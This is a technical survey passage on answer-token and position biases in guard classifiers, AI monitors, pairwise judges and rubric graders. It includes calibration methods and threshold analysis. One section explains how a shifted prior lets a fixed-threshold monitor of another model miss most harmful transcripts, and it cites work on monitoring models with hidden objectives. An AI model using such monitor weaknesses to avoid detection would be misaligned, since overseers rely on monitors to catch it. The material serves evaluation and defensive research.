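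The Llama Guard models' errors on real messages offer some support for a lean towards "safe". Across the three models and the nine datasets that contain both safe and unsafe items, the miss rate was higher than the false alarm rate in 26 of 27 combinations. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 50.0% of the toxic prompts and falsely flagged 5.0% of the others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a balanced dataset, where guard models had much higher precision than recall. Weak evidence or a narrower idea of what counts as unsafe could produce the same errors, so they don't prove that the answer token caused them.

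The blank test ranks WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 in the wrong order. WildGuard gave the blank prompt the higher probability of "safe", so it should be the more lenient of the two, but it was stricter on actual prompts. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, ran both on the same roughly balanced items from six public benchmarks. WildGuard falsely flagged 13.1% of the harmless items and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones, while Llama Guard 3 falsely flagged 4.8% and missed 34.5%. WildGuard's training data overlaps with one of those benchmarks, which may have helped it. But Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, also found Llama Guard 3 more lenient on harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. It cleared 94.8% of them, while WildGuard cleared 77.0%.

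### Blank responses to real prompts

Liu and colleagues then took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuard's test set, replaced only the response to each prompt with a single space, and asked the three Llama Guard models to classify that response.

| Model | "Safe" after a safe prompt (%) | "Safe" after an unsafe prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0 | 21.5 |
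| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9 | 16.4 |

The response was the same in every case and had no content, so the difference must come from the prompt. Llama Guard 3 was largely classifying the prompt, although its task was to classify the response.

A guard needs to read the prompt because, as *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) points out, the verdict on a short reply such as "I'm fully aligned with your thinking" depends on what the user just said. An empty response expresses no agreement, however, so the 16.4% is much harder to justify.

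These results also suggest that response classification has no single prior. Llama Guard 3's average probability of "safe" for an empty response was 98.8% when the prompt was blank, 62.9% when it was safe and 16.4% when it was unsafe. A correction based on the blank-prompt figure would subtract 4.4 from the log-odds of "safe" for every response, even when an unsafe prompt had already pushed the verdict too far towards "unsafe".

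No later guard model seems to have a published result for a blank response, but Lek and colleagues ran a similar test. They paired each of 250 safe responses first with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, the share of responses flagged rose by 42.4 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard, 20.8 for Llama Guard 3 and 13.2 for Llama Guard 4. It rose by less than half a point for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, and Lek and colleagues attribute this small increase to the two models' separate templates for prompts and responses.

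### Expected calibration error

The main aim of Liu and colleagues was confidence calibration, and they were mostly interested in whether removing a label bias would improve it. Their measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the chosen label, and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

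Here n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m and N is the total. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts. For 80 of them, its average confidence is 98% but only 85% are right. For the other 20, average confidence and accuracy are both 65%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0, or 10.4%. Liu and colleagues consider an ECE above 10% poor, and every guard they tested had an average ECE above that threshold.

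ECE values depend heavily on the details of the test. Llama Guard 3 had an ECE of 14.5% on ToxicChat in their study and 7.7% in Lek and colleagues' study, so figures from different papers aren't comparable.

### Three remedies

Liu and colleagues compared three corrections, including temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by a constant T fitted on labelled data. With T = 2, log-odds of 4.0 become 2.0, and a confidence of 98% becomes 88%. Dividing by T never changes a verdict at the usual cutoff of 50%. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts, and used the same value on all the other datasets.

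The other two remedies are contextual calibration, which uses a single space as the blank input, and batch calibration, which uses each whole test set as the batch. Unlike temperature scaling, both can change verdicts. The table gives the average ECE in percent.

| Model | Prompts: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch | Responses: none | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
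| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 26.3 | 25.8 | 29.1 | 22.7 | 19.4 | 19.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 22.2 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 23.2 | 20.5 | 30.2 | 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 16.1 | 15.4 | 21.3 | 24.0 | 22.0 | 30.6 | 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 22.8 | 21.7 | 29.5 | 26.1 | 24.2 | 19.0 | 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.8 | 28.7 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 21.3 | 18.8 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
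| HarmBench (Llama) | – | – | – | – | 28.0 | 26.2 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| HarmBench (Mistral) | – | – | – | – | 17.8 | 14.6 | 26.5 | 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | – | 11.4 | 14.5 | 33.3 | 14.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The gains on prompts are small and depend on which datasets go into the average. Two of the seven prompt datasets contain only unsafe prompts. Most of these guards give "safe" the higher probability when the input is blank, so contextual calibration shifts all their verdicts towards "unsafe", which can only help when every prompt is unsafe. After the correction, WildGuard's ECE was 0.2% or less on both of those datasets, but it rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

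Without those two datasets, contextual calibration raises Llama Guard 3's average from 19.2% to 19.9% and Llama Guard 2's from 20.7% to 22.0%. Only the original Llama Guard and Aegis-Guard Defensive still benefit. Liu and colleagues report false alarm and miss rates only for uncorrected models, so the effect on verdicts is unknown. It could be large, because the correction lowers Llama Guard 2's cutoff for "unsafe" from 50% to 1.1%, the probability of "unsafe" it assigned to a blank prompt.

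For responses, contextual calibration raised the ECE of seven of the nine guards. The paper's explanation is that the prior is harder to estimate when the input has several sentences from both the user and the chatbot. The results on blank inputs suggest another reason. An extreme answer to a blank input may be mostly a correct judgement, in which case subtracting it should raise ECE. Five guards gave "safe" a probability of at least 89% when prompt and response were both blank, and the correction raised their ECE by 6.6 to 21.9 points. For the other four, the change ranged from a fall of 7.1 points to a rise of 2.0.

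Batch calibration worked poorly when guard models classified prompts, and Liu and colleagues suspect that label imbalance was the cause. The imbalance is most extreme in the two datasets that contain only unsafe prompts. On one of them, batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) from 7.6% to 24.9%.

Temperature scaling rarely did much harm, but it helped little when the temperature was fitted on a different dataset. A temperature fitted on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error on WildGuard's test prompts from 20.5% to 16.4%, while one fitted on XSTest lowered it only to 20.4%.

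A classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) can fall while its bias toward one verdict remains. Hu tested general-purpose models as moderators, including Llama-3.1-8B. Temperature scaling cut that model's ECE from about 37% to 12%, but the model flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after scaling.

### Later guards

*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) applied contextual calibration to a newer guard with 0.6 billion parameters. On three benchmarks of agent transcripts and custom policies, the average ECE was 15.3% with contextual calibration, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 7.9% with the paper's own training method. The paper doesn't report the guard's answer to the blank input. F1 scores with contextual calibration and temperature scaling differed by less than 0.3 points on each benchmark, which suggests that contextual calibration changed few verdicts. This guard takes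 its verdict from a separate classification layer, so it has no answer tokens to be biased toward.

Lek and colleagues removed the answer token in a different way. Their guard puts each label into the context in turn and measures how well the label predicts the text:

score = log P(text | "unsafe") − log P(text | "safe")

A positive score means "unsafe". The model never chooses between the words "safe" and "unsafe", so a preference for either word can't directly affect the score, although the score could still be biased for other reasons. Average F1 was 4.1 points lower with an ordinary verdict token from the same model. This comparison is a little unfair to the verdict token, because the model had been trained to predict the text. The verdict token also ranked items less accurately, so a shifted cutoff can't explain the whole difference.

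### Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag"

General-purpose models can answer a moderation question with letters, and the meanings of those letters can be swapped. In Hu's standard prompt, A meant "flag" and B meant "do not flag". Hu tested four models on three benchmarks with these meanings swapped, and separately with the instructions reworded. The table shows some of the results as false alarm rate/miss rate, in percent.

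| Model | Benchmark | A means "flag" | B means "flag" | Reworded, A means "flag" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 68 / 21 | 36 / 12 | 45 / 24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ethics | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46 | 30 / 6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Ethics | 3 / 80 | 73 / 2 | 6 / 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuard | 12 / 27 | 6 / 33 | 13 / 30 |

With the swap, OLMo went from missing four-fifths of the wrong actions in Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgements, to flagging nearly three-quarters of the acceptable ones. Llama still flagged too much, but its average false alarm rate over the three benchmarks fell from 88% to 37%. Much of what looks like an overcautious safety policy in Llama is therefore a preference for A or for the first option, though the swap doesn't show which. The effect is not always a simple shift from one kind of error to the other, since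 both of Llama's error rates fell on the WildGuard items.

Hu reports that the swap reversed the main direction of error in four of the 12 combinations, and the rewording reversed it in one. The study's main comparisons use a single order, so each model's rates also reflect any preference that order produces.

### What a shift does to a monitor with a fixed threshold

Some developers use a general-purpose model to monitor another model. The monitor reads a transcript of the other model's work, or its written reasoning, and returns a flag or a suspicion score. The developer picks a threshold for the score, often one that gives an acceptable number of false alarms.

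Suppose the log-odds of "suspicious" are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a mean of −4 for harmless transcripts and 0 for harmful ones. A threshold of −0.51 gives a false alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the effect of moving the prior by 1 without changing the threshold.

| Change in the prior | False alarms (%) | Misses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.1 | 63 |
| none | 1.0 | 37 |
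| +1 | 4.9 | 16 |

The AUROC is 0.97 in all three rows, so a developer who checks only that number will not notice the shifts. With 100,000 harmless transcripts a day, the upward shift raises false alarms from 1,000 to about 4,900. The downward shift is more dangerous because the alarms nearly stop, which is also what a developer would see with a well-behaved model.

A log-odds shift of 1 is smaller than the changes between successive versions of Llama Guard, whose log-odds of "safe" for a blank prompt were 1.1 in the first, 4.5 in the second and 2.3 in the third. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding five harmless documents to the context changed about 14% of guard models' verdicts on safe queries, and that such documents tended to push verdicts towards "safe".

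A monitor's detection rate can depend heavily on the threshold. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a monitor scored transcripts of models with hidden objectives. On one task, for a model trained to report its own objectives, it caught 5% of the transcripts at a threshold of 80, 9% at 50 and 27% at 20, with wide margins of error. On all the other tasks, it caught nothing at any threshold between 10 and 80. The objectives there were deliberately subtle, and lowering the threshold doesn't help when the monitor has found no evidence.

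### Setting the threshold again

The developer therefore has to reset the threshold whenever the monitor's model, its prompt or the form of the transcripts changes. To hold false alarms at 1%, they can score a sample of known harmless transcripts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. If a change in the prior shifts every score by the same amount, the new threshold shifts by exactly that amount too. This method needs no harmful examples, but the sample must be fairly large. Even with 1,000 harmless transcripts, only about ten will score above the threshold, so the true false alarm rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.6%.

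Setting the threshold on recent unlabelled traffic instead of the harmless sample takes less effort, and it works while harmful transcripts are very rare. But it keeps the number of flags constant, so if the monitored model starts to misbehave often, the threshold will rise with the scores and the monitor will flag no more transcripts than before.

Pham and colleagues measured how poorly a confidence threshold can carry over to new data. They chose the threshold on development data so that their guard model would decide at least 80% of cases itself and send the rest for review. On the three new benchmarks, the guard decided 73% to 78% of cases with their calibration training, but only 34% to 42% without it.

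Reasoning makes a strict threshold harder to set. Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a safety classifier and chose thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms. The model caught 40.0% of unsafe items when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first, although reasoning had improved overall accuracy. When asked to state its confidence in words, it did worse at the same false-alarm limit and caught nothing on several datasets. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were practically zero or one. A modest prior hardly matters for such scores, but the confident false alarms score as high as the correct flags, so no threshold can separate them.

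### What monitor evaluations check

A limited search of published monitor evaluations found none that reports a blank-input test or a label swap. In some of them, a monitor's bias toward one answer token would affect the results. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor reads a model's reasoning about a medical question that came with a planted hint, and answers with a letter from A to D. Only A, which means that the hint influenced the model's answer, counts as a detection, so a monitor biased toward A would report influence too often.

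*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a monitor's flags to score the model being monitored. Among the model's correct answers when given a hint, the score is the share the monitor flags divided by the share the hint can account for, up to a maximum of 1. If the hint accounts for 40% of the correct answers and the monitor flags 20%, the score is 0.5. A monitor more inclined to flag might reach 40% and a score of 1, with no change in the reasoning it reads. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also measures how often the monitor flags cases where the model resisted the hint, which helps reveal a monitor that flags too readily.

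If a monitor answers with letters, swapping the letters requires one more call per transcript. Testing the monitor on an empty transcript requires only one call in total, but a low suspicion score would be correct for that transcript, so this test could expose only a monitor that is too suspicious.

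## Judges that choose between two responses

Many developers use a language model as a judge to pick the better of two responses, and the judge usually gives its verdict as a letter or a number. The developer can check for bias by swapping the responses and asking again. Whichever response comes first normally gets the first letter, so the swap measures the combined influence of token bias and position bias on the verdict, which is called the order effect.

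### Answer tokens as training labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without human labels of harm. A model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. The researchers then listed the responses as (A) and (B) in a multiple-choice question and asked a model which was better according to a written principle. They rescaled the model's probabilities for the two letters to sum to one and used them as training targets for a preference model, which scores one response at a time. Those scores became the reward for training the assistant.

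When a labelling model's answer probabilities are used as training targets for a preference model, any prior towards one answer letter biases the targets. Suppose two responses are equally good and the labeller's prior favours "(A)" by 0.5 in log-odds. The target for the response labelled (A) is then 0.62 instead of 0.50. The preference model isn't given the letters, so it can't learn to correct for the bias.

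Before using these labels, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons with known answers. Reasoning before answering made the larger models considerably more accurate, and averaging the letter probabilities over five samples of reasoning improved accuracy slightly further. Averaging evens out random differences in the reasoning, but it does not remove a preference for "(A)" unless the responses also swap positions.

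In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used models from Google's PaLM 2 family to judge pairs of summaries or chatbot replies. They found position bias in these models, especially the smaller ones. They read the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2" with the responses in both orders, then averaged the two results for each response. If a response gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its label is 0.6.

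Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time over those from a baseline trained only on example summaries. They preferred a model trained on human labels to the same baseline 73% of the time, and one trained on labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model 68% of the time. Averaged labels from a small labeller can therefore train a useful model, although this result doesn't show how much the averaging contributed.

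Later pipelines treated the correction as routine. *HRLAIF* (2024) lists eliminating position bias as one of two basic steps in AI labelling, along with reasoning before the verdict. However, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) still names position bias as an inherent weakness of AI-generated rewards.

### Early measurements

Two papers from 2023 made the order effect widely known. *Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues) showed that swapping the order of two responses could change a judge's preference substantially, and proposed scoring each pair in both orders and averaging the scores. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues) reported position bias as well as biases toward long answers and the judge's own answers.

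Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), studied the effect on a larger scale with three measures. Repetition stability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Position consistency is how often it picks the same response in both orders. Preference fairness describes whether the inconsistent verdicts favour the first position, the second or neither. The last two closely resemble the flip rate and positional skew from the tests on multiple-choice questions.

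The effect varied between judges and tasks. It was stronger when the two responses were close in quality, which matches the results for close calls on multiple-choice questions.

### Three recent judges

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on SummEval, which contains 16 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. Three judges each compared 1,000 sampled pairs of summaries of the same article, seeing every pair in both orders. They had to reply with one letter, A or B for the better summary or C for a tie. They ran at temperature zero, which removes most random variation.

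| Judge | Pairs with an order-dependent verdict | First response both times | Second response both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |

The last column holds pairs on which the judge called a tie in one order and picked a response in the other. Claude-Haiku-4.5 gave a stable verdict on fewer than one pair in ten. When it picked a different summary in each order, it chose the one shown second in all but one case.

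DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more stable. It still chose the second response more often than the first, by 68 to 38. A split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but this tendency affects few verdicts.

These are small, cheap models, and they answered without reasoning, so the table is weak evidence about stronger judges that reason first. It does show that even a recent model from a leading developer can be unsafe to use as a judge with the responses in only one order. The direction of the bias also varies between models. All three of these judges leaned towards the second response, whereas the Qwen3 judges that Villuri and colleagues tested mostly picked the first when forced to choose.

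### The order effect in a Bradley–Terry model

A Bradley–Terry model turns many pairwise verdicts into one score per competitor. If competitor i has score s(i), then

log-odds that i beats j = s(i) − s(j)

A difference of 1 means that i wins 73% of the time. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, add one term for each judge:

log-odds that the judge picks i over j = s(i) − s(j) + a × b

Here a is +1 when i's response comes first and −1 when it comes second, and b is the judge's order effect, which is positive if the judge favours the first response and negative if it favours the second. The competitors are the models that wrote the responses. For each judge, the method finds the competitors' scores and the value of b that make the observed verdicts most probable, so it needs only the verdicts and not the token probabilities.

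The easiest way to separate b from the scores is to show some pairs in both orders, which works like asking a yes/no question and its opposite. If the log-odds of choosing i are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, the score difference is 1 and b is 2.

The position bias b can also be estimated when no pair appears in both orders. Suppose X comes first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X. Adding the three log-odds cancels every score and leaves 3b. Some common designs don't allow this, such as comparing every new model with the same baseline and always putting the baseline second. Raising both b and the baseline's score by 1 then changes none of the predictions, so no amount of data from that design can show whether the new models are better or the judge is just biased toward the first response.

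Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three sets of responses, with every pair shown in both orders. The estimated order effects varied considerably in size and direction. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts on Chatbot Arena, a large set of chatbot replies, depended most on order, so its result on SummEval wasn't limited to news summaries.

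The researchers then discarded 95% of those five judges' verdicts from one of the two orders. A simple Bradley–Terry fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while the fits with an order term stayed stable. These fits also stayed stable after the researchers added eight artificial judges that picked the first response 90% of the time regardless of content.

A single b per judge is a simplification, since the effect may differ from pair to pair. In a simulation, Cai and colleagues let the effect vary across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, about as large as the order effects themselves. The rank correlation between the estimated and true rankings fell from 0.98 to 0.93, which was still better than the 0.89 from human labels alone.

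A judge can disagree with people even after order effects are removed. With these effects removed, the judges' shared ranking still failed a statistical test of fit to human preferences on non-English prompts, in every split of the data where the test could run reliably. A ranking fitted to those prompts alone passed the test.

### What random ordering removes

Many developers put the two responses in random order and ask the judge once. Suppose one response is better by d = 1 and the judge has an order effect of b = 2. The log-odds of the better response are 3 when it comes first, so it wins 95% of the time. They are −1 when it comes second, so it wins 27% of the time. With random ordering, the judge picks the better response 61% of the time on average, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge.

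The table repeats the calculation for other quality differences, with b still at 2. The last column gives the average converted back to log-odds, which would equal d if the judge were unbiased.

| d | Wins when first (%) | Wins when second (%) | Average (%) | Unbiased judge (%) | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 12 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 92 | 18 | 55 | 62 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 95 | 27 | 61 | 73 | 0.45 |
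| 2 | 98 | 50 | 74 | 88 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 99.8 | 88 | 94 | 98 | 2.74 |

Random ordering removes the unfair advantage. Two equally good responses each win half the time, and Cai and colleagues prove that, under this model, the better response always wins more than half the time on average. With enough comparisons, the developer will learn which of two systems is better.

Random ordering still leaves the order effect in every verdict, where it acts as noise. Among 1,000 randomly ordered pairs with d = 1, the biased judge gives about 389 wrong verdicts, compared with 269 from an unbiased judge. About 366 of the 389 come from the 500 pairs in which the better response was second. These error counts give the better response a win rate of about 61% with the biased judge and 73% with the unbiased one. Distinguishing 61% from an even split takes about five times as many comparisons as distinguishing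 73% from an even split.

The average also understates how much better a response is, and small differences shrink proportionally more than large ones. A difference of 0.5 shrinks to 43% of its size, and a difference of 4 shrinks to 68%. The shrunken differences therefore don't add up. If X is better than Y by 1 and Y is better than Z by 1, the averaged log-odds are 0.45 for each step but 1.05 for X against Z, not 0.90. No set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three numbers exactly, although Cai and colleagues point out that the error is small when b is small.

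### Combining the two orders

Lee and colleagues asked in both orders and averaged the probabilities. This has the same expected result as random ordering, which in the example is a label of 0.61 for the better response. Averaging gives every pair that label, which removes the noise from the order, but the shrinkage remains.

Averaging the log-odds removes both. In the example, the two values are 3 and −1, so their average is 1, which equals d and converts back to the unbiased 73%. For two options, this is the reversal product from the multiple-choice tests. Here it cancels any constant preference, because two responses have only two possible orders.

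When the order effect is constant, both averages favour the same response and differ only in the size of the preference. But a judge that reasons before giving its verdict may assign one letter a probability of almost exactly 1, where a small error changes the log-odds greatly. If the judge's interface rounds the other letter's probability to zero, the log-odds are infinite.

A judge that returns only letters forces a cruder rule. A common one accepts a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise calls a tie. If the judge samples its two answers independently, the outcomes for d = 1 and b = 2 are:

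| Outcome | Share of pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| Better response wins in both orders | 26 |
| Worse response wins in both orders | 3 |
| The orders disagree | 71 |

Counting each disagreement as half a win gives 61% accuracy, the same as random ordering. Dropping the disagreements raises accuracy to 88% but leaves only 29% of the pairs.

This rule discards useful information when it calls disagreements ties. The judge's log-odds were 3 in one order and −1 in the other, so it preferred the better response in the first order much more strongly than it preferred the worse one in the second. The rule discards even more information at temperature zero, because the judge always gives the more likely letter. With b = 2, every pair with a quality difference below 2 then becomes a tie, however consistently the judge's probabilities favour one response.

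Such ties also differ from real ones. Applied to Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts on SummEval, the rule would turn at least 908 of the 1,000 pairs into ties, whereas human raters' scores were tied in about 15% of their judgements. Zhang and colleagues let their judges answer "tie" for this reason. They prove that forced choices can't show how many pairs are really tied. A 60-to-40 preference could mean that 60% of the verdicts favour one side and 40% the other, or that half are ties and the rest split 30 to 20.

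### Preference data and win rates

The bias harms preference data most when the order of the responses depends on one of their properties. For example, if a pipeline always puts the newer model's response first, a judge with b = 2 will prefer that response 88% of the time when the two are equally good. A reward model trained on those labels isn't given the order, so it will learn to reward whatever distinguishes the newer model's writing.

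Random ordering prevents this without extra computation, but the noise and the shrinkage remain. If the judge's preference without the order effect were a difference of 1, a reward model fitted to many such labels would learn a difference of 0.45. Small differences shrink by the largest proportion.

Keeping only the pairs where the judge picks the same response in both orders gives cleaner labels, but the reward model then trains mostly on easy comparisons. With b = 2, this filter keeps 88% of the pairs with a quality difference of 4 and 29% of those with a difference of 1. Where token probabilities are available, averaging the log-odds across the two orders keeps every pair.

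Win rates also depend on the judge's order effect, not only on the systems it compares. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect for their three judges with a model much like that of Cai and colleagues. Converted to the same units, b was about −4.7 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, −1.1 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the responses are ordered at random and ties are ignored, a quality difference of 1 would give the better system a win rate of 51% with Claude-Haiku-4.5, 68% with GPT-4o-mini and 73% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A win rate of 51% may therefore reflect an insensitive judge rather than two equally good systems.

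The estimates are rough because they come from single-letter verdicts. In a simulated test with a true effect of 4.0 in these units, the method of Zhang and colleagues gave 2.8, so Claude-Haiku-4.5's actual effect could be larger than 4.7.

Running both orders doubles the cost, so researchers sometimes skip the second order for the most expensive judge. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied whether judges favour answers in English over answers in other languages. They averaged accuracy over both orders for every judge except GPT-5.1, which, because of the budget, compared answers in different languages in only one order. If one language comes first more often in a single-order test, a judge's preference for the first or second position can be mistaken for a preference for a language.

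Running both orders on only a random sample of pairs takes fewer calls. The sample shows whether the judge has an order effect and how large it is, and each remaining pair needs only one call. In a Bradley–Terry model, the estimated b then corrects the scores for all pairs, but it can't restore verdicts that a strong order effect decided. Claude-Haiku-4.5, for example, chose the second summary almost regardless of content, so most of its single-order verdicts contain very little information about quality. In such cases, using a different judge would be better than correcting the scores.

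## Graders that give scores or pass marks

A grader marks one response at a time, so there is no second response to swap. But its prompt often includes a rubric that describes each possible score, and the grader has to choose one. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as a multiple-choice question and tests whether graders favour scores at certain positions in the rubric.

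Six open-weight models graded 2,816 items, which were chatbot answers from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, human-written stories from HANNA and news summaries from SummEval. Each model scored every item under ten orders of a five-point rubric, arranged so that each score appeared twice in each position. Each number kept its description in every order, so a preference for the number 4 would spread evenly across the positions.

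The table shows how often each model chose the first and last entries, in percent. Without position bias, every figure would be close to 20.

| Model | First, SummEval | Last, SummEval | First, HANNA | Last, HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8 | 16.8 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3 | 21.1 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4 | 22.9 | 17.4 | 24.3 |
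| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6 | 24.3 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5 | 31.4 | 13.9 | 29.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first entry in the rubric, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last nearly three times as often as the first on SummEval. Most rubrics run from 1 to 5, so in ordinary use GPT-OSS-20B leans towards low marks and Gemma-3-27B towards high ones.

Telling the graders to ignore the order hardly changed the bias. Giving them worked reference points for both ends of the scale reduced it by about a third. Most models had more bias with two or nine possible scores than with three or five.

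The order of the criteria matters too when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence and fluency. In 58 of 60 combinations of grader and criterion, the score depended significantly on where the criterion stood in the list. Qwen3.5-9B scored stories 0.77 points higher for engagement when that criterion came first than when it came fourth. Part of this effect may come from earlier scores influencing later ones, because the grader writes them all in one reply.

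### When reordering improves agreement with people

Xu and colleagues compared the average score over ten different orders with the average over ten repeats of the usual order. Averaging over different orders gave a detectably higher correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlation rose by 0.075 on HANNA and 0.083 on SummEval for GPT-OSS-20B, and by about 0.02 on each for the nearly unbiased GPT-OSS-120B.

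They conclude that reordering helps mainly when the grader is strongly biased. This makes sense because adding half a point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Bias lowers the correlation only when it hides differences between responses, for example when a grader gives 5 to both a response that deserves 4 and one that deserves 5. But the gain from reordering is only loosely related to the strength of the bias. Gemma-3-12B gained nothing on HANNA despite a clear bias, and Qwen3.5-27B gained 0.076 there with a weaker one.

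Part of the gain comes from averaging. At temperature zero, a grader gives nearly the same whole number each time it sees the same prompt, but averaging its scores across different orders can give a value such as 3.7. Just three orders captured 70% of the gain from ten, and five captured 87%. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones.

Reordering had a larger effect on which response scored highest. When Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to the same prompt, the top response under the averaged scores differed from the top response under the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes may only be broken ties, since four responses marked from 1 to 5 will often share the top score. Still, a developer who trains on the highest-scoring response would often use a different one if they averaged the scores.

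### Favourite numbers

Graders also favour particular numbers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, asked to rate summaries from 1 to 100, overused 90 and 95 and preferred round numbers in general. In *CBEval* (2024), grades for 1,000 student essays clustered on multiples of five. The most common grade was 65, which was also the most common on other datasets and measures, so its frequency is hard to attribute to the quality of the essays.

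*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test because it changes only the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave the top score to 78.9% of 2,284 responses. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of the same responses a 7.0, which is equivalent to only 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 distorted the scores much less, because 2.0, the score the model tended to give, is close to the maximum.

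Few developers would choose such scales, and ordinary scales gave more similar results. But the average score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, was still 97.4 with the 0-to-5 scale and 93.3 with the 0-to-100 scale. A developer who switched scales between two versions of a model could mistake that difference for a decline in quality.

Telling the grader to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent response helped most where answers are clearly right or wrong. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, 64.8% of mathematics scores were more than ten points away from their value on the 0 to 5 scale without this instruction, and 3.2% were with it. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

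Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measure models' number preferences without giving them anything to grade. They ask each model for a random integer within the scoring range and compare the probabilities it assigns to the integers with a uniform distribution. Llama-3.1-8B favoured the highest scores, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended towards 1. The preferences changed when the prompt also described the grading task.

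Their correction subtracts a fraction of the measured preference from each score's log-probability, with the fraction tuned on labelled data. On a sentence similarity task, it raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72, compared with 0.68 for contextual calibration. Almost all of that gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. For the other four models, the two corrections performed about equally well.

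The correction had little effect on a task that asked models to rate the helpfulness of a response from 0 to 4. Most of the models gave too many 3s, but they seldom chose 3 as a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. As with the blank inputs in earlier sections, a model can favor one answer when it has nothing to judge and another when it is grading.

### Averaging scores by their probabilities

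A developer can also use the probabilities of all the scores instead of only the most likely one:

expected score = Σ k × p(k)

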